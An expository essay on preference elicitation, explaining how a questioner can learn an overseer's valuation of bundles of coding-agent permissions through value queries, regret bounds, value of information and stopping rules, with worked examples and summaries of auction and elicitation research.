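In a pairwise model, the questioner can ask for the exact value of each behaviour alone and of each pair, then find the model's terms by subtraction. For n behaviours, this takes n + n(n − 1)/2 queries. Fewer aren't enough in general, because the model has that many unknown terms and each answer gives only one equation. The table shows how the number of queries rises with the size of the largest group of behaviours that may interact. The last column gives the total time at one minute per query.

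| Largest interacting group | Queries for 4 behaviours | Queries for 20 behaviours | Time for 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (additive) | 4 | 20 | 20 minutes |
| 2 (pairwise) | 10 | 210 | 3.5 hours |
| 3 | 14 | 1,350 | 22.5 hours |
| 4 | 15 | 6,195 | 103 hours |
| Any size | 15 | 1,048,575 | 2 years |

With four behaviours, the pairwise assumption saves only five queries and is mainly useful for checking answers against each other, but with twenty it makes the task possible. Conitzer and colleagues found that the number of value queries needed grows faster than any polynomial once the interacting groups become large enough.

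Knowing which pairs interact reduces the number of queries more. If the questioner knows that each of the twenty behaviours interacts with at most three others, and knows which ones, there are at most 30 pair terms, so 50 queries are enough.

Finding out which groups interact can take many queries. Lahaie and Parkes (2004), in *Applying Learning Algorithms to Preference Elicitation*, use an algorithm by Schapire and Sellie that learns any valuation with t non-zero terms, whatever the size of the groups and without assuming free disposal. The algorithm uses at most (nt + 1)(t² + 3t)/2 value queries, plus at most nt + 2 queries to check whether the current model is right and, if not, where it fails. The coding agent example has nine non-zero terms, so the limit is 1,998 value queries, although the full table has only 15 entries. For twenty behaviours and 30 terms, the limit is 297,495. These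 are worst-case limits, but they show that the word "polynomial" should give an overseer little reassurance, since in this literature it means only that the count doesn't grow exponentially.

The tree-shaped formulas that Zinkevich and colleagues studied need far fewer queries. If a tree has only SUM and MAX nodes, the questioner again asks about each item and each pair. Two items meet at a SUM node if the pair is worth the sum of their values, and at a MAX node if it is worth only the larger value. From these relations the questioner can work out the whole tree, starting at the top. Adding ALL nodes keeps the number of queries proportional to n². Zinkevich and colleagues also give polynomial procedures for trees with more general nodes, such as one that counts only the k best inputs, and for their patent valuations, which add up positive terms.

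Models fitted to the same answers can predict different values for a larger bundle. Suppose three safety checks are worth 4, 3 and 2 points alone, but overlap so much that only the best one in a bundle counts. The pairs are then worth 4, 4 and 3. A tree with one MAX node correctly predicts that all three together are worth 4. A pairwise model fitted to the same six answers predicts 2, because it subtracts the overlap once for every pair.

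The questioner does not need to know beforehand which model is right. Santi, Conitzer and Sandholm (2004), in *Towards a Characterization of Polynomial Preference Elicitation with Value Queries*, proved that if two classes of valuations are each easy to learn with value queries, so is their union. The questioner learns the valuation under each assumption in turn, looks for a bundle on which the two results disagree, and asks about it. For the three checks, one more query about all of them together is enough to show which model is right.

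A valuation can be simple to describe and still take many queries to learn. Blum and colleagues construct bidders who value a bundle at the sum of its known item values (1, 2, 4 and so on), except that each bidder has one secret bundle worth half a point more. Each bidder can be described in one sentence, yet finding the best division of n items between two of them can take 2^n − 1 value queries, because only a query about a secret bundle returns anything other than the known sum.

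### Learning a list of alternatives

When free disposal holds, as it does for permissions given to an agent that always uses them well, a list of bundles can replace the table of terms. Lahaie and Parkes adapted a classic learning algorithm to find such a list:

1. Start with an empty list, which puts the value of every permission set at 0.
2. Ask a demand query in which each permission set has a charge equal to the value that the list currently predicts for it. The overseer either says that no set is worth more than its charge, in which case the list is complete, or names one that is and gives its value.
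3. Trim the named set with the removal test described earlier, which leaves out every behaviour that adds nothing and takes at most n value queries.
4. Add the remaining set to the list with its value, and return to step 2.

Removing any behaviour from the set left after step 3 lowers the set's value. The set must therefore be on the true list, because an unlisted set always gets its value from a smaller set inside it. It is also new to the current list, because it is worth more than that list predicts.

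In the example, the procedure could run like this:

| Round | Set the overseer names | Removed without loss | New entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TRMU, worth 6 | U | TRM at 6 |
| 2 | TRU, worth 5 | R | TU at 5 |
| 3 | TM, worth 3 | nothing | TM at 3 |
| 4 | T, worth 2 | nothing | T at 2 |
| 5 | R, worth 1 | nothing | R at 1 |
| 6 | none | | list complete |

Huang and colleagues give a maximum of B demand queries and nB value queries for a list of B bundles over n behaviours. Lahaie and Parkes count one more query, for the last round. With five bundles and four behaviours, the maximum is 5 + 20 = 25 queries, more than the 15 needed to ask about every bundle. The run in the table takes fewer queries than its maximum because some answers are used twice, but the overseer still answers six demand queries and gives 11 different values. With twenty behaviours, a list of five bundles takes at most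 5 + 100 = 105 queries, about one ten-thousandth of the number of possible bundles.

The demand queries here are a little easier than those in an auction, because the overseer can name any set worth more than its charge and doesn't have to find the best one. The overseer needs to consider every set only for the last answer, which is that no set is worth more than its charge.

If a single overseer names the best set in the first round, the rest of the list matters only if circumstances change. For example, if the company later forbids unreviewed merges, the questioner can immediately see from the list that the best remaining permission set is TU, worth 5.

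Learning a list of bundles through value queries alone can be impractical. Blum and colleagues describe Dana Angluin's example of a buyer who will pay $1 for any bundle that contains a complete pair of shoes, or for one particular bundle that has a single shoe from every pair, each chosen by coin flip. With 20 pairs, learning this valuation with value queries alone takes at least 524,288 queries on average, because the answer for any other bundle of odd shoes reveals almost nothing. The list has only 21 bundles, so with demand queries the maximum is 21 + 840 = 861.

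This guarantee holds only if the questioner can price whole bundles. Blum and colleagues proved that if the questioner can price only single items, the number of queries needed to find the best division still grows exponentially with the square root of n for some pairs of bidders with short lists.

The guarantee also depends on the length of the list. If an overseer values each bundle by adding up positive values for its behaviours, ten behaviours give a list of 1,023 bundles. The guarantee then allows up to 11,253 queries, while an additive model would need ten.

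### Finding a good bundle without learning the rest

A questioner who only wants a good outcome can ignore most of the valuation. Blum and colleagues give an example in which each bidder values a bundle at 1 if it has at least a certain number of items and at 0 otherwise, except that one bundle of exactly that size is also worth 0. Learning such a valuation for 20 items can take at least 167,960 value queries, because the questioner has to find the exception. Finding the best division of n items between two such bidders takes at most 4 + log₂ n queries, or about eight for 20 items. The questioner finds the size by binary search, then asks a few more questions to find a division that avoids the exception.

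Hudson and Sandholm measured the savings for less artificial valuations. They simulated two bidders with random values and free disposal, made ten runs at each problem size, and counted the queries needed to find the best division and prove it was the best. With ten items, there were 2,046 values to learn.

Asking for values in random order saved almost no queries, because the questioner can't stop until the last necessary answer arrives, and in a random order that answer usually comes late. Hudson and Sandholm proved that if the best possible questioner needs q of Q queries, one that asks in random order needs at most (Q + 1)·q/(q + 1) on average. With q = 9 and Q = 15, that bound is 14.4 queries.

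When the questioner still chose at random but skipped every bundle that the bidder could no longer win, the average number of queries at ten items fell to 361, about 17% of the total. Alternating value queries with comparisons reduced this to the equivalent of 324 value queries, if each comparison counts as a tenth of a value query.

Letting bidders tighten rough bounds gradually also reduced the effort needed. In runs with eight items, exact bounds on everything would have taken 1,020 units of effort. The questioner found the best division with 230 units, or 172 when it also used comparisons.

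A seemingly more sophisticated rule, which picked the bundle that appeared in the most remaining divisions, did worse. It queried either every bundle or roughly half of them, depending on how it broke ties.

These percentages come from competing bidders, but skipping bundles that can't win also works for an overseer. In the example, the questioner can do this without a pairwise model. Two all-else-equal questions can establish that adding T or R never lowers the value. Any bundle missing T or R or both is then no better than the same bundle with both included, which leaves only TR, TRM, TRU and TRMU. Four value queries (with answers 2, 6, 5 and 5) or three comparisons then show that TRM is the best of all 16 bundles.

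The number of questions then depends on how many behaviours might do harm. If five out of twenty might, the questioner can ask 15 all-else-equal questions about the others and then find the best of the 32 remaining bundles with 31 comparisons, for 46 questions. This can go wrong if the overseer misjudges one of the other 15 as harmless. Running the tests may look safe, for example, but a test could delete records from a database that another team is using.

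### When answers are wrong

The counts so far assume that every answer is correct. Suppose instead that the overseer picks the better of two similar bundles 71% of the time. If the questioner asks five times and the errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

10 × 0.71³ × 0.29² + 5 × 0.71⁴ × 0.29 + 0.71⁵ ≈ 0.85

Three answers would give about 80%, and reaching about 95% takes 13. Repeating each of the example's 15 comparisons five times brings the total to 75.

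Even then, the best bundle may lose. If the questioner arranges the 16 bundles as a knockout tournament, the best one has to win four times. If every comparison were as close as this one, it would win the tournament about 25% of the time with single answers and 52% with majorities of five. Most real comparisons are easier, and when the best bundle loses to a close rival, that rival is nearly as good.

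Errors in value queries can do more damage, because the pairwise model extends small mistakes to large bundles. When the questioner has asked only about single behaviours and pairs, the prediction for a bundle S of k behaviours is:

v(S) = (sum of the values of its pairs) − (k − 2) × (sum of its single values)

If the answers have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1 point, the prediction for TRM has a standard deviation of 2.4 points, which is more than TRM's lead over TU. For a bundle of ten behaviours, the standard deviation rises to 26 points, because the formula multiplies the value of each single by eight. If answers were exact, 210 questions about singles and pairs would be enough for twenty behaviours. Since real answers contain errors, the questioner should also ask about some larger bundles close to those the agent might carry out.

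The procedure for learning a list is fragile in a different way, because it checks whether two values are equal. If an overseer values TRMU at 6 and then mistakenly values TRM at 5.5, the questioner would keep U, and the list would include a permission that adds no value. A questioner who expects small errors should ignore differences below some margin.

One person's errors are seldom independent. Overseers remember what they said last time and tend to repeat it. More importantly, many errors come from mistaken beliefs. An overseer who thinks the test suite catches every fault in an upgrade will overrate TU every time they are asked.

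Suppose the overseer has such a misconception about a fifth of the comparisons and always gets those wrong, but answers the rest correctly about 89% of the time. Overall accuracy is still 71%. Taking the majority of five answers now raises it only to 79%, and no number of repetitions can raise it above 80%. Asking again in different words or on another day helps with slips and forgotten details, but doesn't correct the misconception. A second reviewer might not share the misconception, but may also want different things from the agent. When the two disagree, the questioner therefore still has to find out whether one of them is mistaken.

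## Choosing the next question and deciding when to stop

An overseer won't answer hundreds of questions, and some of the answers will be wrong. The questioner should pick questions that could improve the final choice, and stop when no remaining question is worth the overseer's time. Maximum regret measures how much worse the current choice could be than the best alternative, and the value of information measures how much another answer would improve the choice on average.

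### Regret with part of the valuation unknown

Let V be the set of valuations that fit the answers so far. The pairwise regret of choosing bundle A instead of B is the largest amount by which B could turn out to be better:

PR(A, B) = max [v(B) − v(A)], over every v in V

The maximum regret of A is its pairwise regret against its worst rival:

MR(A) = max PR(A, B), over every bundle B

The minimax-regret choice is the bundle with the smallest MR.

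Suppose the questioner knows every term in the coding agent example except the pair terms for RM and MU, which could each be anything from −5 to 5. Call them x and y. Five bundles could then be the best one:

| Bundle | Value | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| TU and TRU | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| TRM | 3 + x | −2 | 8 |
| TMU | 6 + y | 1 | 11 |
| TRMU | 6 + x + y | −4 | 16 |

The other 11 bundles are worth less than TU whatever x and y are. The next table gives the pairwise regret of each choice against each rival.

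| Choice | Against TU or TRU | Against TRM | Against TMU | Against TRMU | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TU or TRU | 0 | 3 | 6 | 11 | 11 |
| TRM | 7 | 0 | 13 | 8 | 13 |
| TMU | 4 | 7 | 0 | 5 | **7** |
| TRMU | 9 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 9 |

The difference for TMU against TRM is (3 + x) − (6 + y) = x − y − 3, which reaches 7 when x is 5 and y is −5. The difference against TRMU is x, so it can't exceed 5. Subtracting TMU's lowest value from TRMU's highest would give 15, but y would have to be −5 in one bundle and 5 in the other.

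The minimax-regret choice is TMU, whose maximum regret of 7 occurs when it is compared with TRM. An overseer who wanted the best guaranteed value (the maximin choice) would instead take TU, which is certain to be worth 5, while TMU might be worth only 1. Minimax regret doesn't select TU because it counts a missed gain as a loss, and TU could miss a gain of 11.

The questioner now asks for the MU term, and the overseer answers −4. TMU is then worth 2, TRMU is worth 2 + x, and TRM is still worth 3 + x. TU can now lose at most 8 − 5 = 3 points, to TRM. TMU could lose 8 − 2 = 6 points to TRM. TRM could lose 5 − (−2) = 7 points to TU, and TRMU could lose 5 − (−3) = 8 points to TU. The choice becomes TU, which ties with TRU at a maximum regret of 3.

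Next, the questioner asks for the RM term and hears 3. TRM is worth 6; TU, TRU and TRMU are each worth 5; and TMU is worth 2. The choice is TRM, with a regret of 0.

### Asking about what could change the choice

The questioner can also use the table of regrets to decide what to ask. Only terms that affect the current choice or its worst rival can account for the regret between them, so the questioner can concentrate on those. Regan and Boutilier (2009) tested this idea in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* on sequential decisions, where each action changes the situation and therefore which rewards are available later. A problem with 10 states and 5 actions has 50 rewards to learn, one for each action in each state.

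They asked bound queries at the midpoint of a reward's current range, and compared two ways of choosing which reward to ask about. One picks the reward with the widest range. The other, the current-solution rule, multiplies the width of each reward's range by how often the minimax-regret policy, or its worst rival, would collect that reward, and picks the reward with the largest product.

In 20 random problems of this size, the current-solution rule brought maximum regret to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, which is less than two per reward. The policy was close to optimal after fewer than 50, and the remaining questions served to prove it. When questioning ended, the ranges still had 67.8% of their original total width. Asking about the widest range instead left only 15.6%, but reduced regret more slowly. The current-solution rule selected no questions about most rewards and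 up to eight about a few important ones.

Regan and Boutilier also simulated a system that shares computing resources between two servers, with 900 combinations of state and action. Maximum regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions. Using the rule, the questioner asked about only 12% of the combinations on average, compared with just over 68% when working from the maximin policy. All answers in these simulations were correct. In the server problem, the questioner approximated regret because exact calculation becomes slow as problems grow.

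In the coding agent example, the current-solution rule ranks MU and RM equally, because MU is part of the current choice, TMU, RM is part of its rival, TRM, and both terms have a range of 10 points. Looking one step further breaks the tie. After any answer about RM, the questioner can find a bundle with a maximum regret of 4 or less, whereas after an answer about MU the lowest maximum regret could still be 5. If the questioner had asked about RM first and the answer had been 3, the choice would have been TRMU, with a maximum regret of 2. A questioner willing to accept that would have stopped there, asking one question fewer but choosing a bundle one point worse than the best.

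### The value of an answer

Maximum regret ignores how likely each valuation is. If the questioner can put probabilities on them, the value of information of a question q is the expected value of the choice made after hearing the answer, minus the expected value of the choice made now:

VoI(q) = Σ P(a)·max E[v(S) | a] − max E[v(S)]

The sum runs over the possible answers a, and each max runs over the bundles S. The result cannot be negative if the probabilities are right, because the questioner can keep the original choice. It is zero if no answer would change that choice.

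After the MU answer, TU is worth 5 and TRM is worth 3 + x. If x is equally likely to be anywhere between −5 and 5, TRM is worth 3 on average, so without another answer the questioner picks TU. An exact answer about RM changes the choice only if x is above 2, which has a 30% chance. The gain is then between 0 and 3 points, or 1.5 on average, so the question is worth 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45 points.

The same calculation applies to the first question. If x and y are independent and equally likely to take any value in their ranges, asking about RM first is worth 1.25 points and asking about MU first is worth 0.8. In this example, RM is therefore the better first question by both average gain and worst-case regret.

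**Learning facts that don't matter.** Many systems choose questions by information gain instead, which is the expected fall in uncertainty:

IG(q) = H(now) − Σ P(a)·H(after a)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) proves that information gain equals the expected distance between the questioner's beliefs before and after the answer, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The paper is about experts' beliefs about cause and effect, but the result holds for other beliefs too. A question therefore scores highly on information gain if its answer is expected to change the questioner's beliefs a lot, even if the choice stays the same.

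Suppose that the overseer, instead of giving a number for RM, compares two bundles:

| Comparison | What it reveals | Information gain | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRM or TM? | Whether x is above 0 | 1 bit | 0.25 points |
| TRM or TU? | Whether x is above 2 | 0.88 bits | 0.45 points |

A questioner who maximises information gain asks the overseer to compare TRM with TM, because the answer splits the possibilities evenly. But the choice of bundle depends on whether TRM is better than TU. Asking that directly is worth nearly twice as much, and exactly as much as learning the precise number for RM.

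A question can gain information without helping to choose the best bundle. If RM is known to be 3 and MU is equally likely to be anywhere from −50 to −4, asking whether MU is below −27 would gain a full bit, but TRM is the best bundle for every value of MU in that range.

Some systems use a cruder measure, the uncertainty of the answer. *BED-LLM* (2025) gives the example of asking someone about ice cream to learn their taste in films. Their answer is hard to predict, so the question scores well on uncertainty, but its information gain is zero because the answer reveals nothing about films. A question about film genres that the cinema isn't showing would still score well on information gain.

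Information gain is more sensible when nobody knows yet how the answers will be used. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) points out that decision theory doesn't directly cover such cases, because the value of information depends on a particular decision. An overseer who expects the agent's tasks to change might reasonably answer a few questions about behaviours that don't matter today.

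### When to stop

After the MU answer, the questioner has to decide whether to ask about RM. Suppose the question would cost the overseer 0.5 points' worth of time and effort. Four possible rules give these results:

| Stop when | State after the MU answer | Ask about RM? |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum regret is 0 | 3 | Yes |
| Maximum regret is at most 2 | 3 | Yes |
| The chance of having the best bundle is at least 90% | 70% | Yes |
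| No question is worth more than it costs | 0.45 against 0.5 | No |

On average, the question isn't worth asking. In 70% of cases, the answer wouldn't change the choice. Here the answer would have been 3, which would have raised the value of the choice from 5 to 6, a gain of twice the penalty for asking, but the questioner couldn't have known that beforehand.

The rules disagree because the regret threshold depends only on the worst case. That threshold makes sense for harms the overseer could not recover from, such as a merge that destroys customer data. For routine work, a questioner who insisted on low maximum regret would use a lot of the overseer's time ruling out unlikely small losses. The calculation also doesn't determine the right tolerance, so a figure such as 2 points needs a separate justification.

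A confidence threshold does not account for the stakes. If every value in the example were ten times as large, the chance of having the best bundle would still be 70%, but the question would be worth 4.5 points instead of 0.45, and clearly worth asking. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave language models an animal guessing game, where a correct answer was worth 1 point, and a medical diagnosis task, where it was worth 10. With the same penalty per question in both tasks, the model that used the value of information kept asking about the diagnosis for several rounds after a confidence threshold would have stopped it.

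The stakes also grow when one choice will apply many times. If the overseer is setting a policy for ten similar changes, the answer about RM is worth 4.5 points in total, but the overseer gives it only once. A questioner who counts only the answer's value for the current change will stop asking too early.

Researchers have also built stopping rules on information gain. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), which studies robots that learn from people's preferences, scores each question by its information gain minus a penalty for asking it. It proves that, under this objective, the robot should stop exactly when every question's score is negative. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) tuned a fixed penalty on 100 simulated users and tested such a rule on 100 others. In every environment, the rule stopped near the point where total information gain minus total penalties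 was highest. Someone still has to decide how many points one bit of information is worth, and the comparison of TRM with TM shows that this value varies from one question to the next.

### What it costs to bother someone

At the earlier exchange rate of ten minutes per point, 0.5 points is five minutes of the overseer's time. An overseer might well need five minutes to put a number on the effect of a rollback script, but perhaps only one to say whether they prefer TRM or TU. The comparison is just as valuable and would take only 0.1 points' worth of time, so it is worth asking even though the numerical question isn't.

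Braziunas and Boutilier suggest scaling the expected reduction in regret from each type of question by a factor for how hard the question is to answer. They didn't use such factors in their simulations, but they did try strategies limited to the easiest questions. Comparisons of a few attributes at a time worked very well early on, although questions about bounds did better overall. Such factors are often guesses, since few studies measure how long people take to answer.

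*A Cost-Effective Framework for Preference Elicitation and Aggregation* (2018) measured the cost of answering ranking queries by paying workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to rank hotels. It fitted a line to the time they took and priced that time at $3.16 an hour, which gave a cost of 0.028 + 0.0012k dollars for picking and ordering the top k of ten hotels. This is about 33 seconds for naming the best hotel and 45 seconds for ranking all ten, so most of the effort evidently went into reading the options. An overseer who has just picked the best of several bundles could therefore rank the others with little extra effort, although bundles of agent behaviours are probably harder to compare than hotels.

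Subtracting a question's cost from its value makes sense when the questioner can stop at any time and the overseer can use the time saved for something else. Dividing value by cost makes more sense when the overseer has already set aside a fixed half-hour and the aim is to get as much as possible out of it. *Elicitation-Augmented Bayesian Optimization* (2026) therefore divides, because subtraction can favour a question with a large total value but a poor return per minute. For example, subtraction ranks a question worth 2 points with a cost of 1 above a question worth 0.6 with a cost of 0.1 (1 against 0.5), although the second returns three times as much per unit of cost.

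*QUIVER* (2026) divides each question's information gain by the burden of answering it to choose between comparisons and questions in which people adjust a quantity. It uses an estimate from earlier research that adjustments are 15% more burdensome, so an adjustment question must provide at least 15% more information than a comparison to be chosen.

People may also stop answering if the questions are too burdensome. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) uses earlier responses to estimate how likely people are to answer a question with a given number of options, and includes this in its calculation of the question's expected information. An eight-option question might reveal more than a two-option question, but it may not if half the respondents skip it.

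In a long session, some questions probably burden the overseer more than others. The fortieth is likely to take more effort than the fourth because the overseer is tired, and a question that interrupts other work is a greater burden than either. Dong and colleagues make the simplest assumption, that every question is equally burdensome, and describe it as a first approximation, since modelling mental effort accurately is a research problem of its own.

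### Recent comparisons of selection rules

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest recent test of value against information gain. Its assistant receives an ambiguous request and keeps a short, weighted list of what the user might mean. It simulates the user's possible answers to a question, estimates how much each would improve its response, and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. A second version differs only in that it uses information gain.

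On a set of ambiguous factual questions, using GPT-5.4-mini, the information-gain version and a rule based on an entropy threshold gave answers of similar quality to the value-based assistant's but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. In a household task that involved cooking to a user's hidden preferences, the value-based assistant satisfied 56–59% of those preferences. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Even an assistant that always asked did about 6 percentage points worse than the value-based one. When users could easily correct an answer afterwards, the value-based assistant asked fewer questions, because acting and being corrected would reveal the same information.

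With reasoning effort set above "low", GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions unless a separate calculation determined when it should ask. All the users in these experiments were language models, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues say the next step is to test with real people.

Dong and colleagues found more mixed results. They compared the value-based rule with alternatives such as fixed numbers of questions and confidence thresholds, and gave each alternative the setting that worked best in hindsight. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the combined animal and diagnosis tasks.

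| Cost per question | Value-based rule | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

When the penalty for asking was highest, the best policy was to ask nothing. A questioner with accurate probabilities would have done at least as well on average as one that asked nothing, so the model probably overestimated how much its questions would help. Its stated probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diagnoses, where the stakes were highest.

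Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, compared rules for learning how people weigh six goals of a transplant system, such as years of life gained and fairness to disadvantaged patients. Their method starts with comparisons that quickly narrow the possible weights, then eliminates candidates from a large list until one remains. In simulations with 20 sets of weights, it needed fewer comparisons than minimax regret, and random comparisons failed to reach the target within 250. A recent method that searches one attribute at a time was equally fast when answers were perfect, but their method's error was 30% lower when answers were noisy.

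Minimax regret may still be a good way to choose a bundle despite this result. Zilberstein and colleagues had to adapt it to aim for an accurate estimate of all six weights, which would be useful for transplant policies not yet designed. An overseer choosing from a fixed list of bundles rarely needs every weight.

The researchers also ran their method with 26 people from academic communities. People needed 39.8 comparisons on average, with a range of 17 to 74. Some gave up, after an average of 8.3 comparisons, and the researchers left them out of the results. The learned weights correctly predicted 75.8% of people's answers to ten new comparisons each. The early dropouts matter as much as the average, because a method that gives good results only after 40 questions is no use to an overseer who leaves after eight. Each question should therefore improve the bundle that the overseer would get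 by stopping right after answering it.

When there are many possible bundles, finding a good question can take too long. *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization with Active Learning* (2025) prepares a pool of 10,000 candidate solutions before the session and picks questions from it, favouring candidates that look good or whose quality is still uncertain. On a product configuration problem and a routing problem, this approach usually gave better solutions than an older method, and on the routing problem it needed considerably fewer questions to reduce regret to 10%.

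The exact value of information from a comparison was long considered too hard to calculate. *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning* (Wu and Gardner, 2026) derives an exact formula for the value of asking one more question under a widely used statistical model. Choosing questions with this formula often beat other rules on standard test problems, but the paper also presents a case in which it does poorly.

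Dueling bandit algorithms need no model of values. They record how often each option beats each of the others, add a margin for uncertainty that shrinks as comparisons accumulate, and ask about pairs that could still contain the winner. Wang, Sun and Li argue in *Preference is More than Comparisons* that this avoids the errors of a wrong model but requires too many answers, so they let each answer also count towards similar options. Even 16 bundles make 120 pairs, so an overseer would have to rely heavily on this sharing. It could mislead, because TRM and RM look similar but differ by 8 points.

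### Priors, mistakes and looking one question ahead

The figure of 0.45 points for the RM question depends on the questioner's prior, the probabilities it started with. If the term's probability is highest at 0 and falls in a straight line to zero at −5 and 5, the question is worth only 0.18 points. If the term is equally likely to be anywhere from −2 to 5, the question is worth 0.64, and giving up 0.5 points to ask it makes sense. TU's maximum regret is 3 under all three priors. A questioner who has no good reason for a particular prior should try several, and treat the decision to stop as settled only if they all lead to the same decision.

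Regret needs no prior, but in its usual form it assumes every answer is correct. Suppose the overseer compares TRM with TU and picks TU by mistake. The questioner concludes that x is at most 2, so TU has a maximum regret of 0 and there is nothing left to ask. The overseer loses a point, even though TU was calculated to be optimal.

Errors also reduce the value of information. If the overseer answers this comparison wrongly 10% of the time, however far apart the bundles are, the comparison is worth 0.16 points instead of 0.45, because switching to TRM by mistake could lose up to 7 points. Once the error rate passes about 15.5%, the comparison is worth nothing, since the questioner would do better to keep TU whatever the overseer said. Real overseers make more mistakes when bundles are close in value, where mistakes do less harm, so the true loss of value is probably smaller.

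In *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models*, Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues (2024) tested how well three methods find a simulated person's favourite among 1,000 options when the answers have a 10% error rate. The options differed on three to six criteria. For each possible set of weights on the criteria, their own method counts how many of the answers so far would have to be mistakes. It keeps every set whose count is within two of the lowest, and stops when all the remaining sets rank the same option first. The table gives the average number of comparisons each method used and how often it found the right option.

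| Criteria | Minimax regret | Value of information | Counting mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.6 (60%) | 12.1 (97%) | 10.7 (100%) |
| 4 | 7.8 (34%) | 17.9 (99%) | 22.2 (100%) |
| 5 | 11.9 (34%) | 26.5 (97%) | 30.4 (97%) |
| 6 | 16.7 (28%) | 35.9 (100%) | 35.9 (100%) |

Minimax regret stopped much sooner because it treated every answer as correct. The scores may make it look worse than it was, since a recommendation counted as wrong even if it was nearly as good as the favourite. Counting mistakes was as accurate as the value of information, needed no prior, and took about 0.04 seconds per question instead of 3 to 5. In a separate test with four criteria, its accuracy fell to 88% when a quarter of the answers were wrong.

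A questioner can also allow for mistaken answers when calculating regret. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) keeps a valuation under consideration if a limited amount of error could explain the answers that contradict it. Maximum regret then falls more slowly, so the overseer has to answer more questions, but the guarantee still holds if some answers are wrong.

Almost all these methods look only one question ahead, which can make them stop too soon. Suppose the RM term is either −2 or 2 and the MU term is either −5 or −1, with all four combinations equally likely. TRMU is then worth 7 if both terms take their higher values and at most 3 otherwise, while TU is worth 5. After a favourable answer about just one term, TRMU is worth 5 on average, no more than TU. Neither question therefore has any value by itself, and a method that looks one question ahead stops immediately. Asking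 both is worth 0.5 points, because a quarter of the time it raises the value of the choice from 5 to 7. If each question deducts 0.2 points, the best plan is to ask one and continue only if the answer is favourable. The average deduction is then 0.3 points, which leaves a net gain of 0.2.

How often this happens in practice is unclear. *Project Hermes* (2026), which asks questions to check health predictions from wearable devices, reports that choosing one question at a time achieved 94% of the information gain of planning three ahead, and took 1–2 seconds instead of more than 30. But the data were synthetic, and information gain can rise steadily even when the choice changes only after the last answer. Complements make such cases more likely, because a larger bundle may become the best only if several terms are all favourable. Before stopping, the questioner can therefore calculate the joint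 value of asking about two or three terms in the same promising bundle.

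## Showing a provisional bundle and taking corrections

A questioner can recommend a bundle before it has finished asking questions. It shows the overseer the bundle that looks best so far and asks what is wrong with it. This gives the overseer something definite to react to, but the questioner also decides what the overseer looks at.

### Provisional results in an auction

In an auction with several rounds, provisional feedback is a tentative allocation, usually with prices, that bidders may still reject. Lahaie (2007), in *A Modular Framework for Multi-Agent Preference Elicitation*, mentions procurement auctions that simply tell bidders the current winning bids. The competitive-equilibrium combinatorial auction is more systematic. Each bidder has a proxy, a program that bids on their behalf from what it has learned about them. As Huang and colleagues describe it, the auction runs as follows:

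1. Each proxy sends the auctioneer its current list of bundles and their values. The list may start out empty.
2. The auctioneer finds the allocation with the highest total value according to the lists. It then sets prices at which every bidder would be content with their bundle, if the lists were right.
3. Each proxy asks its bidder whether they would rather have a different bundle at these prices.
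4. If every bidder is content, the auction ends.
5. Otherwise, the proxy of each bidder who objected asks for values, corrects its list, and the auction returns to step 1.

Suppose a northern and a southern radio licence are for sale. The first bidder tells their proxy that the two together are worth 5, and the second tells theirs that the northern one is worth 4. The auctioneer provisionally gives both licences to the first bidder for 4, the lowest price that matches the second bidder's offer. The southern licence alone has a price of 0 because it isn't on either bidder's list as a separate item. But the first bidder values it at 2, and would rather have it for nothing (a gain of 2) than pay 4 for both (a gain of 1). The bidder objects, and the proxy adds the southern licence to the list at 2. The best allocation now gives the southern licence to the first bidder and the northern one to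 the second, for a total value of 6. The second bidder pays 3 and the first pays nothing. Both accept, provided that neither has any use for the other's licence alone.

Lahaie proves that an objection always exposes an error in the proxy's model. Let A be the bundle on offer, B the one the bidder prefers, p the prices, v the bidder's true values and m the values in the model. The auctioneer chose the prices so that

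m(A) − p(A) ≥ m(B) − p(B)

while the bidder's objection means that

v(B) − p(B) > v(A) − p(A)

If the proxy's model ranks bundle A at least as high as bundle B at the current prices, but the bidder prefers B, the model must be wrong about the value of at least one of them. Asking the bidder for both values will therefore reveal a mistake. If the bidder accepts A, the proxy gets no correction. In Lahaie's simulations, bidders were more likely to accept bundles in a version with lower prices, and that version needed more rounds.

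The auction can end before the proxies have learned the bidders' full valuations. In simulations with 20 items and three bidders, for whom items were often complements, learning the rest of the valuations after the auction would have taken 17% to 44% more value queries. Ending early saved no queries with XOR lists, which Lahaie attributes to how the test valuations were generated. The simulated bidders always answered truthfully, as did the language models that Huang and colleagues used as bidders.

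### The same loop with one overseer

With a single overseer, the questioner can drop the prices and ask, "What would you change?" Lahaie's argument in this simpler case is that if the model ranks TU first but the overseer prefers TRM, the model must be wrong about at least one of those two bundles.

In the example, after the overseer has given the MU term as −4, the questioner could show this:

| Part of the display | Content |
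|---|---|
| Provisional bundle | Run the tests and upgrade the dependencies |
| Left out | Rollback script; merging without review |
| Predicted effects | The tests check the new packages; the change waits for a human reviewer |
| Predicted value | 5 points |
| Nearest rival | Run the tests, write a rollback script and merge without review |
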